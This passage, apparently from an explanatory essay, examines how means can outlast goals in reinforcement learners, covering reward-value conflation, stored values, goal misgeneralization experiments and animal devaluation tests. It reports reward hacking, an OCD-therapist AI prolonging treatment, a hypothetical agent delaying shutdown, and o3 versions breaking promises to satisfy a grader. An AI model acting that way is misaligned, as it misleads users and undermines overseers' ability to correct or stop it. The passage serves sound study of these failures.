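They distinguish the true reward r, which expresses what a person wants for itself, from a proxy reward r̂, which the agent maximises. The agent runs indefinitely, so they judge a policy by its average reward per step. The value V*(s) measures how much more reward the agent can expect, starting from state s and following the best policy, than it would collect at the long-run average rate. A proxy conflates reward and value if it is a mixture of the two:

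c × r̂(s) + k = (1 − β) × r(s) + β × V*(s)

The positive number c only rescales the proxy and k only shifts it, so neither affects which policy is best. The degree of conflation, β, is greater than 0 and at most 1. When β = 1, the proxy rewards states entirely for their value.

The example has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay".

| State | True reward per step | Result of "move" | Result of "stay" |
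|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | Reaches the instrumental state with probability ε, otherwise remains | Remains |
| Instrumental state | −1 | Reaches the terminal state | Remains |
| Terminal state | M | Returns to the common state | Returns to the common state |

Suppose M is 20 and ε is 1 in 100. An agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one in the instrumental state and one in the terminal state. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 per cycle of 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step, which is the best any policy can do.

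Now suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives the instrumental state a reward of 1 instead of −1.

| Policy | Proxy reward per step | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Always move | 21 / 102 = 0.21 | 19 / 102 = 0.19 |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in the instrumental state | 1 | −1 |

The agent enters the instrumental state and never leaves. No policy has a lower average true reward, and even an agent that never left the common state would do better. A proxy reward of 0.2 for the instrumental state would have been enough to cause this behavior.

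The instrumental state is unpleasant in itself, but an agent that has reached it has finished the long wait. If the common state's value is 0, the instrumental state's is 18.6 and the terminal state's is 19.8. Mixing even a little value into the proxy therefore makes the instrumental state much more attractive. The proxy reward of 1 corresponds to a β of about 0.10, but the agent's behaviour changes once β reaches about 0.06. When M is large and ε is small, this threshold is roughly 1/M + ε.

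Marklund and colleagues prove in their first theorem that any degree of conflation produces this outcome if M is large enough and ε is small enough. An M greater than 9/β² and an ε less than β/3 are sufficient. For a β of 0.01, that means an M above 90,000 and an ε below 1 in 300. Less extreme values are often enough, as the example shows, but slighter conflation requires a rarer and more valuable terminal state.

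### Learning the wrong reward from human choices

Designers often infer the reward from people's choices instead of writing it themselves. They show people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, ask which is better, and train a program to find a reward that explains the choices. The standard method assumes that people prefer the clip with more reward.

But people also consider what is likely to happen next. Someone who wants correct stacks will prefer a clip of the robot lifting a part to one of it dropping a part, though neither clip contains a stack. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, give the example of a person who wants only to win at chess. That person will often choose the clip in which a player captures the opponent's queen, but only because the capture makes winning more likely.

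The mistake matters when circumstances change. In another example from Marklund and colleagues, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, and her AI assistant has to work out why. If she enjoys vegetables, it should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream.

Their second theorem shows how far the standard method can go wrong. Suppose that each comparison shows two single moves from the same state, and that people judge a move by the reward in the clip plus the value of the state it leads to. The starting state's reward is the same in both clips and cancels out, so people's choices depend only on the difference in value between the two resulting states. The program has no separate place to record value, so it has to explain the choices with reward:

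r̂(first result) − r̂(second result) = V(first result) − V(second result)

With unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. If people's estimates of value are correct, this is complete conflation (β = 1). With longer clips, the program learns a mixture of reward and value.

A third theorem applies this result to the three-state example. An agent trained on the learned reward will stay in the instrumental state whenever M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). If ε is 0.01, any M above about 1.01 is enough. With M = 20, staying earns 18.6 of the learned reward per step, while the intended cycle averages 0.38.

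Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) found in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* that people reward means in practice. They trained agents on nine video games, using comparisons of gameplay clips made either by contractors or by a program that knew the real score. They told the contractors to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but the contractors favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. This created "reward pits" that trapped agents in repetitive, fruitless behaviour. Agents trained on the contractors' choices did clearly worse than those trained on the program's in three games and better in one, probably because rewarding progress helped there.

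Marklund and colleagues draw on a different result from the same study, in which Ibarz and colleagues froze a learned reward and trained a new agent on it. The agent sometimes earned more and more of this reward while its real score collapsed. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key, the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues explain this as the agent treating a means as an end.

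That description fits the behaviour, but people's expectations may not have caused it. The frozen rewards seem to have come from comparisons made by a program that followed the real score. The reward network may have learned to reward scenes that often came just before points. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when they froze the reward, because people who keep judging new clips can rate a trick lower once it appears.

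### When the harm is severe

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment sensitive to conflation: the agent cannot often visit the states with high reward, and it can often visit some state that has high value but a reward well below average. The stacking robot's environment would have both properties if the robot had to wait a long time for new parts after each stack but could hold a part over the stack indefinitely. If new parts arrived immediately, a small reward for holding one would be much less likely to stop the robot from stacking.

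They imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists may ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute at first, then for gradually longer. A reward learned from therapists' choices between transcripts might credit each short success. Cured patients leave and bring no more reward, so the AI could get the most reward by asking for one-minute successes indefinitely. The researchers accept that a well-intentioned provider would notice and fix this, but warn that the AI might then settle on some other means.

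The other hypothetical case concerns an agent whose user wants it to shut down. If the learned reward gives credit for steps toward shutdown, the agent may stay on to keep taking them. This differs from the more familiar worry that an agent will resist shutdown because it can't achieve its goals once it is off.

These cases illustrate the mechanism but don't show how common it is. The first theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect that real learned rewards will rarely be exact mixtures of reward and value. They leave a more general theorem and experiments in realistic environments to future work.

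### The same values as potentials

The value function that ruins the agent's behaviour when used as a reward is harmless when used as a potential. In the three-state example, suppose the designer keeps the true reward and uses the values 0, 18.6 and 19.8 as potentials, without discounting. The agent receives a bonus of 18.6 for entering the instrumental state and 1.2 for going on to the terminal state, then loses 19.8 when it returns to the common state, so the bonuses over a full cycle sum to zero. If the values were used as the reward, the agent would receive 18.6 for every step it stayed in the instrumental state. With the values as potentials, staying there brings a bonus of 18.6 − 18.6 = 0 and the true reward is still −1 per step, so the agent keeps moving.

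People's choices may sometimes teach a program something closer to the harmless version. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) suggests that people judge each move by how far it falls short of the best one available. If so, the program learns the "optimal advantage", which is zero for the best action in each state and negative for any other. Shaping the true reward with the true values gives the same quantity on average, so using the optimal advantage as a reward preserves the best policies.

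A learned approximation is less safe because its errors may not cancel over a loop, a route that ends where it began. If a loop has a slightly positive total reward, the agent can repeat it forever and never finish its task, like the circling bicycle. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will finish even when it would do better to continue. Knox and colleagues compared agents that used the learned function as a reward with agents that just took the highest-scoring action in each state. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and the loop totals correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of those.

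An explicit potential doesn't have this weakness. Its differences cancel around any loop even if the designer's estimates are badly wrong, so a poor potential may slow learning but leaves the best policy unchanged.

Marklund and Van Roy propose learning reward and value as two separate functions. Reward counts at every step of a clip and value only for its final state, so a program can tell them apart given enough varied clips. They tested this with two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid. One wrongly believed that the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side, so the two often chose differently. The method recovered the same reward from both, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

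Learning was faster when both clips in a pair ended in the same state, because the two values then cancelled out. The simulated people chose exactly as the method assumed, apart from random variation, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work with real people. Designers can still choose clips this way. For example, to find out whether someone cares how the robot lifts a part, they can show that person two different lifts that end with the part in the same grip.

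## How a means can outlast the goal it served

Suppose the engineers remove the stacking robot's goal, so that a correct stack is now worth nothing to it. If the robot practised only as a means to that goal, it should stop at once. If it still goes back to the side bench to practise, it may be relying on an estimate of practice's value that it stored when correct stacks still mattered, or it may have come to want practice for its own sake.

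These explanations predict different behavior. If the robot's estimate of the value of practice is merely outdated, the robot should lower it as it finds that practice no longer brings reward. But if practice has become a terminal goal, the robot has no mistake to discover, so it has no reason to stop.

### How a stored value forms

The Bellman equation requires the probability of every possible next state. Temporal-difference learning, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton set out in 1988, needs no such knowledge. The agent moves from state s to state s′, receives a reward r, and adjusts its estimate of the state it has just left:

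new V(s) = V(s) + α × [r + γ × V(s′) − V(s)]

The expression in brackets is the prediction error, the gap between what the agent expected from s and what it expects after taking one more step. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of this gap the agent closes with each update.

Suppose a buzzer sounds whenever a new part arrives. The robot then grips the part, holds it over the stack and sets it down correctly, which earns a reward of 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the robot never fails, γ is 1, α is 0.1 and all its estimates start at zero.

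On the first run, the buzzer leads to a grip that the robot values at zero, so the buzzer's value stays at zero. Only the last state, holding the part over the stack, leads directly to the reward, and its value rises to 0.1. On the second run, gripping leads to that state, now valued at 0.1, so the value of gripping rises to 0.01. The buzzer's value first rises on the third run, to 0.001.

| Runs completed | Value of the buzzer | Value of gripping | Value of holding over the stack |
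|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| 30 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Value has moved backward from the reward to the earliest sign of it. The buzzer ends up with the same value as the grip, although it does nothing to produce a stack. These values can outlast the reward because the robot stores them without recording where they came from.

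### After the reward stops

Now suppose correct stacks stop earning anything, but the robot continues its routine. Each visit to the last state reduces that state's value by 10%. After 7 visits the value has fallen by about half (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48), and after 22 it is just under a tenth of what it was.

| Runs since the reward stopped | Value of the buzzer | Value of gripping | Value of holding over the stack |
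|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| 22 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| 52 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

The earlier states take longer to lose their value because each one's value falls only after the next one's does. The buzzer takes 27 runs to lose half its value and 52 to drop below a tenth. Practice comes well before any particular stack, so it could be among the last things to lose its appeal for a robot of this design.

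By contrast, a robot that plans from a model of its world never goes to the bench once stacks are worthless, because it recalculates the value of practice and finds that practice is worthless too. Animals can also use something like a model. Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reinforcement Learning* describes Edward Tolman's rats, which built maps that helped them learn more quickly how to reach a reward in a maze.

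Stored values change only with experience. If the engineers switch the robot off for a year, it will have the same estimates when they switch it back on. Many trained neural networks also stop learning once people put them to use, so their estimates stay the same even after repeated visits that bring less reward than predicted.

The tables also assume that the robot keeps a separate number for each state. A neural network represents states with shared features, so a worse-than-expected result in one state can lower its estimates for others or leave a related estimate too high. Bordelon, Masset and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Dynamics of Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning*, noted that researchers still lacked a good theory of how such features affect learning over time. The figures of 7 and 22 visits therefore illustrate the process but are a poor guide to how long a large network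 would take.

### The successor representation

An agent can also store part of the calculation and work out the rest when it needs it. In the successor representation, which the neuroscientist Peter Dayan proposed in 1993, the agent stores a forecast of where it will go. It combines this forecast with what each place is worth now:

V(s) = sum over s′ of M(s, s′) × R(s′)

M(s, s′) is the number of times the agent expects to visit s′ after starting from s, with later visits discounted. R(s′) is the reward for being in s′.

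In an earlier example, the robot lifted a part 75% of the time and then stacked it correctly 80% of the time. With a discount factor of 0.9, each part on the bench gave it 0.54 expected stacks. Suppose the robot stores this figure and multiplies it by the current value of a stack. A part on the bench is worth 0.54 if a stack is worth 1, and its value falls to 0 as soon as stacks become worthless.

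Suppose instead that stacks keep their value but the gripper wears out and drops everything it lifts. The forecast of 0.54 is now wrong, and the robot will correct it only gradually, as it drops one part after another. The successor representation therefore reacts quickly to a change in the goal and slowly to a change in what leads to it.

| What the robot relies on | If stacks become worthless | If lifting no longer leads to stacks |
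|---|---|---|
| Stored values | The pull fades over many visits | The pull fades over many visits |
| Successor representation | The pull vanishes at once | The pull fades over many visits |
| Planning from a model | The pull vanishes at once | The pull vanishes once the robot corrects its model |

The forecast also depends on how the robot used to behave. If the engineers now want parts placed in a bin the robot has never used, its forecast includes no visits to that bin, so it assigns no value to picking up a part. A planner could work out a route to the bin on its first try.

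People seem to fall somewhere in between. In 2017, Ida Momennejad and colleagues found that people adjusted better when the rewards in a task changed than when the routes to them did, as the successor representation predicts. But they adjusted to new routes better than an agent with only a stored forecast could.

An agent built on Sutton's Dyna design has both stored values and a model. Between real actions, it rehearses others in the model and updates its stored values from the results. If the robot learned that stacks were worthless, it could bring its value for the buzzer below a tenth before the next part arrived by rehearsing the routine 52 times. How long a means outlasts its goal in such an agent depends on how much time the agent has to rehearse.

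### When the agent regards the delay as a fault

No real agent can recalculate everything before each act, so some delay in updating is unavoidable. Yudkowsky argues that an agent that can reflect on its own goals should see itself as approximating an agent that needs no instrumental goals.

An agent with this view would treat a leftover urge to practise as a malfunction. It would want to find and correct the delay for the same reason it would want to repair a faulty camera, since both lead it to choose badly by its own standards. Slow updating then does little lasting harm, though it can still do some before it is corrected, particularly if the agent does something it can't undo, such as cutting up good parts to make practice blocks. The agent has to check the urge against its terminal goal, because if it used the stored value that produced the urge, it would find nothing wrong.

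A means may also outlast its original goal for good reason. Yudkowsky points out that it can become attached to a different goal, or to several at once. If the engineers switch the robot from stacking to packing boxes, a steady grip is still useful and the robot should keep practising it.

Some rules are worth following even when they look pointless. A traveller who always leaves for the airport half an hour early will waste that time on most trips. Yudkowsky argues that the habit is still a means to an end, because arriving late is far worse than wasting half an hour, and the traveller can't foresee everything that might cause a delay, such as a twisted ankle in the terminal.

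Yudkowsky also described a case in which people might benefit from treating a means as an end. Someone who swears an oath could allow for the 1% chance that breaking it will make sense, but knowing they would break it under enough pressure might halve their resolve. They could therefore be better off making it unthinkable to break the oath. Yudkowsky doubted that this reasoning would apply to AIs, which may not lose resolve in the same way.

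In people, a repeated means often becomes automatic. Yudkowsky notes that getting into the car to go to work is probably a reflex, and that a commuter thinks of it as a step in a plan only when something goes wrong. Such a habit is close to a stored value. A commuter may drive toward the office on a day off out of habit, without having come to love the office.

### Mill on money and virtue

John Stuart Mill described a more lasting change in *Utilitarianism* (1861). He held that people want only happiness for itself, so he had to explain why some seem to want virtue for itself. He began with money, which at first is no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles" except for what it buys. But because money so regularly accompanies the satisfaction of other desires, people come to want it for its own sake, and may want to possess it more than to spend it.

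Mill gave the same account of power, fame and virtue. He recommended the love of virtue over the others because it makes people useful to those around them, whereas the love of money often makes them harmful.

Mill added that the love of money can keep growing while the desires it once served fade. A stored estimate of money's value should instead fall, because a miser who no longer buys anything repeatedly finds that money leads to nothing further. Mill explains this love by association. His miser resembles the AI that would flash its monitor all night because flashes used to come with thunder.

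To defend his claim about happiness, Mill said that money and virtue become parts of a person's happiness once the person wants them for themselves. G. E. Moore objected in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that coins can't be part of anyone's pleasure, and that Mill had blurred the distinction between means and ends. The objection damages Mill's theory of what is good but not his observation about misers, since someone who wants coins but nothing they can buy no longer wants them as a means.

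### Allport's functional autonomy

The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937) that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but become independent of them. He made this idea central to his theory of personality. A man who first went to sea to earn a living may still long for the sea years later, when he is a rich banker. A craftsman may insist on careful work after it has stopped bringing him praise or security, and even when it costs him money.

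Allport also applied this to skill. A student may take a course only because the college requires it, but become absorbed in the subject and stay interested long after the requirement stops mattering.

His evidence included an experiment in which Willard Olson repeatedly put collodion, an irritating substance, on rats' ears. The rats scratched, and weeks later, when Olson could find no irritation left, they still scratched far more than untreated rats. This shows that an act can outlast its cause, but the scratching could have been a habit, and the experiment doesn't suggest that the rats had come to want to scratch.

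Peter Bertocci argued in 1940 that Allport had not explained how a mere means acquires a driving force of its own, and that the motives Allport called independent might still draw on more basic ones. The banker who longs for the sea, for example, may miss adventure or the company of a crew. In that case the sea is still a means, but to a different goal.

In 1942 David McClelland offered an even simpler explanation: an apparently independent motive may be an old one that has not yet died out. Animals often persist longest at acts that were rewarded only occasionally, and much of what people learn in ordinary life is rewarded just as irregularly. The temporal-difference rule with a fixed learning rate doesn't produce this effect, because it removes the same fraction of a value on every unrewarded visit, but an agent that estimates whether the rewards have stopped does. This is why the curious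 AI that expected one discovery in a thousand tries persisted through about 6,000 failures, even though it still wanted only the discoveries.

Allport later divided functional autonomy into "perseverative" autonomy, which covers routines and addictions, and "propriate" autonomy, which covers interests and values that have become part of a person's sense of self. In doing so he conceded something to his critics, since much of his early evidence, including the rats, belongs with the routines. The division also doesn't explain how an interest becomes part of a person's sense of self. McClelland's account fits the student less well, because the student's interest grew after the requirement had gone, when a leftover motive should have been shrinking.

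### Subgoal alienation and goal drift

Ben Goertzel brought the same idea into AI under the name "subgoal alienation". An agent adopts one goal because it serves another, and the adopted goal survives after the original has disappeared or lost its importance. He thought designers might want to minimize this, though it happens often in humans. For example, someone may still enjoy a game they took up as practice for something they no longer care about.

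Goertzel also applied the term to evolution, as in the example of Bob playing with his puppy. That case is different because Bob never had the goal of raising children, so his play has not outlasted any goal of his own.

Goertzel also suggested that play can change an agent's top-level goals. Play imitates things a mind can't yet do and is partly random, so it may lead the mind beyond the goal the play was modelled on. He welcomed this, and thought an organism that values growth, including unpredictable growth in its own goals, should value play for that reason.

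He did not say how the change would happen, and it wouldn't happen in every design. In a causal goal system, toppling towers can change the robot's beliefs about which acts lead to stacks, but not its desire for stacks. The risk is greater in a learner whose goals come from whatever has rewarded it, because play exposes it to new rewards. A robot that gets extra reward for surprising events might knock over a tower by accident and learn that collapses bring more reward than stacks.

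A robot that wants only stacks has no reason to welcome such a change, but it might accept some risk of it. With 100 attempts, the robot makes 48 stacks if it practises first and 20 if it starts at once. If practice might also turn it into a robot that makes no stacks, practising is still the better choice unless the chance of this is above 28/48, or about 58%. The robot would choose a safer way to practise if one were available.

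### What reward cannot tell apart

A trained network can also learn to pursue a means without ever having pursued the goal. Suppose the robot trains in a workshop where every part it lifts ends up correctly stacked. A policy that aims to lift parts and a policy that aims to stack them make the same movements and receive the same reward. Training adjusts the network according to its actions and rewards, and these don't distinguish the two policies.

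Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, uses a term that helps here. A cognitive pattern is a computation inside an AI that influences what it does, and training can increase or reduce its influence. Suppose one pattern aims at lifting and another at stacking, and each controls some of the robot's attempts. In a simple model of selection, each round of training changes the odds between them as follows:

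new odds = old odds × (average reward under the lifting pattern / average reward under the stacking pattern)

If both patterns earn the same reward, the fraction is 1 and the odds never change, so whichever pattern was more common at the start stays more common. Suppose instead that a lifted part is useless in 2% of situations, and that the lifting pattern earns half as much as the other in those situations. Its average reward is then 0.99 of the other's. If it began with odds of nine to one in its favour, the two would be equally common after about 219 rounds.

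Real networks don't divide so neatly, but a behaviour's starting frequency does seem to matter in large models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares language models before and after reinforcement learning. A model's state beforehand partly indicated how it would behave afterwards, but some behaviours became much more or less common. Combining a behaviour's starting frequency with its advantage under the reward predicted these changes more accurately. A related formula, with one constant fitted on a single run, predicted increases in reward that had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs.

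### Keys and chests

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of agents that learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than what training rewarded. This differs from a failure in which the agent loses its abilities and no longer acts competently.

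In one of their tasks, which Matthew Barnett had proposed in 2019, a simulated mouse moves through a maze that contains keys and chests. It picks up any key it reaches. If it reaches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens and the key disappears. The mouse earns reward only for opening chests, so keys are useful only as a means.

The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In a training maze with three keys and six chests, for example, the mouse can open three chests and needs every key. In a test maze with six keys and three chests, it can again open three chests but needs only three of the keys.

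The researchers trained the agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated mazes. In the test mazes, it routinely took detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chests. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed how many keys it was carrying. Its average reward was much lower than in training. The paper does not report how often each behaviour occurred.

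Langosco and colleagues describe the agent as having learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest this goal was easier to learn than the intended one, partly because the mouse comes across keys more often than it opens a chest. Pursuing keys also worked well in training, where chests were plentiful and the mouse could concentrate on finding keys.

A picture of a key cannot open a chest, and an agent chasing one has usually collected all the keys it needs. Even if the agent mistook the picture for a real key, it should have gone to the chests if it wanted keys only to open them.

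Other features of the experiment limit what it shows. The agent didn't learn during the test, so it would have behaved the same way whether it was acting on a leftover estimate of the keys' value or had come to treat keys as a lasting end. Training also gave it little reason to hurry, because with a discount factor of 0.999, a detour of 100 steps reduced a chest's value by only about 10%. The chests also still earned reward during the test. The causal link had changed, so that an extra key no longer led to an extra chest.

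### When the stored value and the behaviour disagree

A second game from the same paper helps separate stored values from learned behaviour. In CoinRun, an agent runs from left to right past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always beside a wall at the right end. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end.

The training method produces a policy, which chooses the actions, and a value estimate, which guides the policy's training. Across 950 images from different stages of the levels, the estimate was much higher near the end of a level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference.

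In the next test, the agent could pass through the end wall. Its value estimate was highest just before the wall, so an agent that followed this estimate would have stayed there or come back. All 114 times it reached the wall, the agent went straight through and kept running right. Neither the value estimate, which favoured being near the wall, nor the policy, which favoured moving right, had picked out the coin.

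Correcting a stored value may not be enough to change what a trained agent does. The policy learned from the value estimate during training but did not use it afterwards to choose actions.

Some variety in training helped. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent was much more likely to go for it in the test. In another game, an agent trained to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze kept heading for that corner in tests. It still did so when the cheese's position in training varied within a small region there, and stopped relying on the corner only when the region was quite large. The amount of variety an agent needs seems to depend on the task.

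*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) returns to keys and chests and defines an alternative goal that counts collected keys as well as opened chests. In most mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, the two goals require similar behaviour. With 10 keys and 3 chests, an agent that also values keys will usually make long detours to collect them.

The remedy named in the title is to train the agent to minimise its largest regret, the amount by which its reward falls short of the best possible in a given maze. Ordinary training raises the average reward, so a few mazes with too many keys have little effect on it. An agent trained to minimise its largest regret has to do well in those mazes too, however rare they are. This works only if the training set contains such mazes or a method can find them.

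### Varied training and general strategies

Training an AI on many different tasks may not prevent a means from outlasting its goal. Variety can help separate the two, but it may also favour patterns that work across many tasks, and some of those patterns are means.

*Physics of RL*, an essay with a simple mathematical model, explains why by comparing learning each task's own tricks with learning to reason about what will earn reward. Suppose a developer can run 1,000 training attempts. With one task, the agent gets all 1,000 attempts to learn its tricks, but with 100 tasks it gets only ten at each. A way of thinking that carries over fully from one task to another still benefits from all 1,000.

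In the essay's simulations, the general strategy of reasoning about reward gained from variety only if it gave some advantage on average and carried over between tasks at least as well as the specific skills did. The model also assumes that an agent that reasons about reward gains nothing from getting better at a task directly, which the essay describes as unrealistic. One reader objected that the model leaves out the effort that learning takes. If reasoning about reward works only on top of the specific skills, a network may gain more from improving those skills.

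In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues develop a more general framework, called Trait Selection Decomposition, and test it on several training set-ups. It measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Researchers could use such measurements to test the hypothesis in *Physics of RL* that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

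Some evidence suggests that reward-seeking grows during training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They gave copies of each version opposite beliefs about what its grader, the program that scores its answers, rewards. In one test, the model could complete a task only by breaking a promise. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completing the task, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%.

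Developers want the task done well, and a grader's approval is only a means to that. Højmark and colleagues note that a model might pursue approval as an end or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals, and their measure counts both. The effect may not be universal. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

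Skill is also a general means, since it helps with almost any task. *Physics of RL* says that its reasoning applies to other widely useful patterns, such as the pursuit of power. If that reasoning is right, varied training should also favour a tendency to practise and explore, provided that practice increases reward within the period over which training counts it. The spread of these behaviours and ways of thinking wouldn't imply that the agent wants skill for itself. A reader of the essay made a similar point about arithmetic, which is useful nearly everywhere without being a goal.

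Whether practice remains a means depends on what varies during training. Suppose the robot trains on many different parts but always has 100 attempts. A robot that always practises and one that practises only when it expects to gain both make 48 stacks, so training can't favour either. Now suppose that half the jobs allow only 50 attempts, too few for the full 40 practice attempts to increase the number of stacks.

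| What the robot does | Stacks with 50 attempts | Stacks with 100 attempts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never practises | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Always practises first | 8 | 48 | 28 |
| Practises only when it expects to gain | 10 | 48 | 29 |

Training favours practice over no practice by 13 or 14 stacks, but it favours the robot that treats practice as a means over the one that always practises by only one stack. If working out whether practice will be worthwhile takes more effort than one stack is worth, training will favour the robot that always practises.

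## How to tell which kind of motive an agent has

With 100 attempts, a stacking robot rewarded only for stacks practises exactly as much as one that also receives a reward of 0.5 for each practice attempt, so an observer cannot tell from either robot's behaviour why it practises. The two robots behave differently only when something changes, such as the number of attempts or the reward for a stack.

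Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, note that an agent's preferences never fully determine its reward. For example, doubling every utility changes none of the agent's choices, so no experiment could detect the change, and observers don't need to detect it. The reward for practice, however, does affect what the robot does, but only in conditions the observer may not have seen.

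An experimenter can create such conditions by changing the goal, the causal link between means and goal, or the agent's belief about that link.

| Why the robot practises | If stacks become worthless | If it learns that scrap teaches it nothing |
|---|---|---|
| It expects practice to produce more stacks | Stops at once | Stops at once |
| It relies on stored values | Tapers off | Tapers off |
| It has a drive toward unfamiliar movements | Continues until the movements are familiar | Continues until the movements are familiar |
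| It wants practice for itself | Continues | Continues |

The test has to change what the robot believes, because the robot acts on its beliefs. If the engineers swap the scrap for blocks that behave nothing like the parts, a robot that practises purely as a means will keep practising if it hasn't noticed the swap. They could instead leave the scrap alone and convince the robot, falsely, that practising on it is useless. If the robot then stopped, it must have been practising for what it expected to gain.

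A robot that keeps practicing after being told that skill no longer serves its goal is harder to interpret. It may have another use for skill, such as packing boxes, or it may not have understood what it was told. A drive toward unfamiliar movements can also look just like a love of practice, as long as the robot keeps finding new ways to topple a tower.

### The devaluation test

Psychologists face the same problem with a rat that presses a lever for food. The rat may press because it wants the food and expects to get it, or because past rewards have made pressing a habit.

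Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, found a way to separate these explanations. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food and received another kind for free. The researchers then gave some rats an aversion to the food they had worked for and others an aversion to the free food. Experiments of this type create the aversion by injecting a rat with lithium chloride after it eats, which makes it ill. When the rats could press the lever again, this time without receiving any food, those averse to the food they had worked for pressed less than the others.

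The lever had to deliver no food in this test, because otherwise the rats could have learned by trial and error that pressing it now led to something nasty. With no food coming from the lever, they had to combine two facts they had learned separately, that the lever produced this food and that this food was now disgusting. The comparison with the other rats was also important because illness might have made any rat less active. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

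The rats therefore pressed at least partly for the food. The experiment doesn't show that they wanted food for itself, since the result would be the same if food were only a means to something else.

### How overtraining changes the result

Adams reported in 1982 that the result depends on how long the rats have trained. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less after devaluation, but rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as rats that still liked the pellets, even though the overtrained rats would no longer eat them. This fits a stored value or a habit better than a new desire to press the lever for its own sake, but the test alone can't rule out such a desire.

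*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* notes that many studies replicated Adams's finding. The paper explains the finding as a compromise between speed and accuracy. Working out the consequences of an act takes time, and after long training in an unchanging situation, doing so is rarely useful enough to justify the delay.

Long training doesn't always have this effect. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats pressed less for alcohol if they had just had some, both after 50 training sessions and after at least 100. Some rats became more sensitive to this devaluation as training went on.

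The evidence in people is weaker still. An earlier study found that overtraining produced habits in healthy volunteers. They pressed keys for M&Ms or Fritos, in either one session or six sessions over three days, and then ate one of the snacks until they wanted no more of it. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts to induce habits in the laboratory, including attempts to repeat that study. In some of the other experiments, participants were simply told that an outcome had lost its value. The researchers suspect that this encourages people to think about their goals, which could hide a habit.

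### Acts several steps from the reward

The robot practises long before it completes any particular stack, so it matters how the test works on the early steps of a sequence of actions. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) trained sixteen thirsty rats to perform two acts in order. Half had to pull a chain and then press a lever, and the other half did the reverse. They worked for water at first and then, in a single session, for sugar solution. Eight rats received lithium chloride straight after the sugar to put them off it. The other eight received it six hours later, too late to have that effect.

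The next day, with no reward available, the rats that disliked sugar performed the first act as often as the other rats did, but the second act less often.

In a second experiment, all the rats became ill right after having the sugar. Half of them then tasted it again, while the other half tasted only water. In the test, the rats that had tasted the sugar again performed the first act less often than those given water. Tasting the sugar again made no difference to the second act. Balleine and colleagues conclude that acts close to a reward depend on a learned attraction to whatever accompanies it, while earlier acts depend on how good the reward was when the animal last experienced it.

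A robot with only stored values would have to repeat the whole sequence many times before its value for the first act fell. The rats needed only to taste the sugar again, so they must have retained some knowledge that the first act led to it. Until then, they kept performing that act for sugar they would no longer have liked, and an experimenter who stopped the test at that point might have concluded that they enjoyed pulling chains in itself.

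### A repellent cue that became attractive

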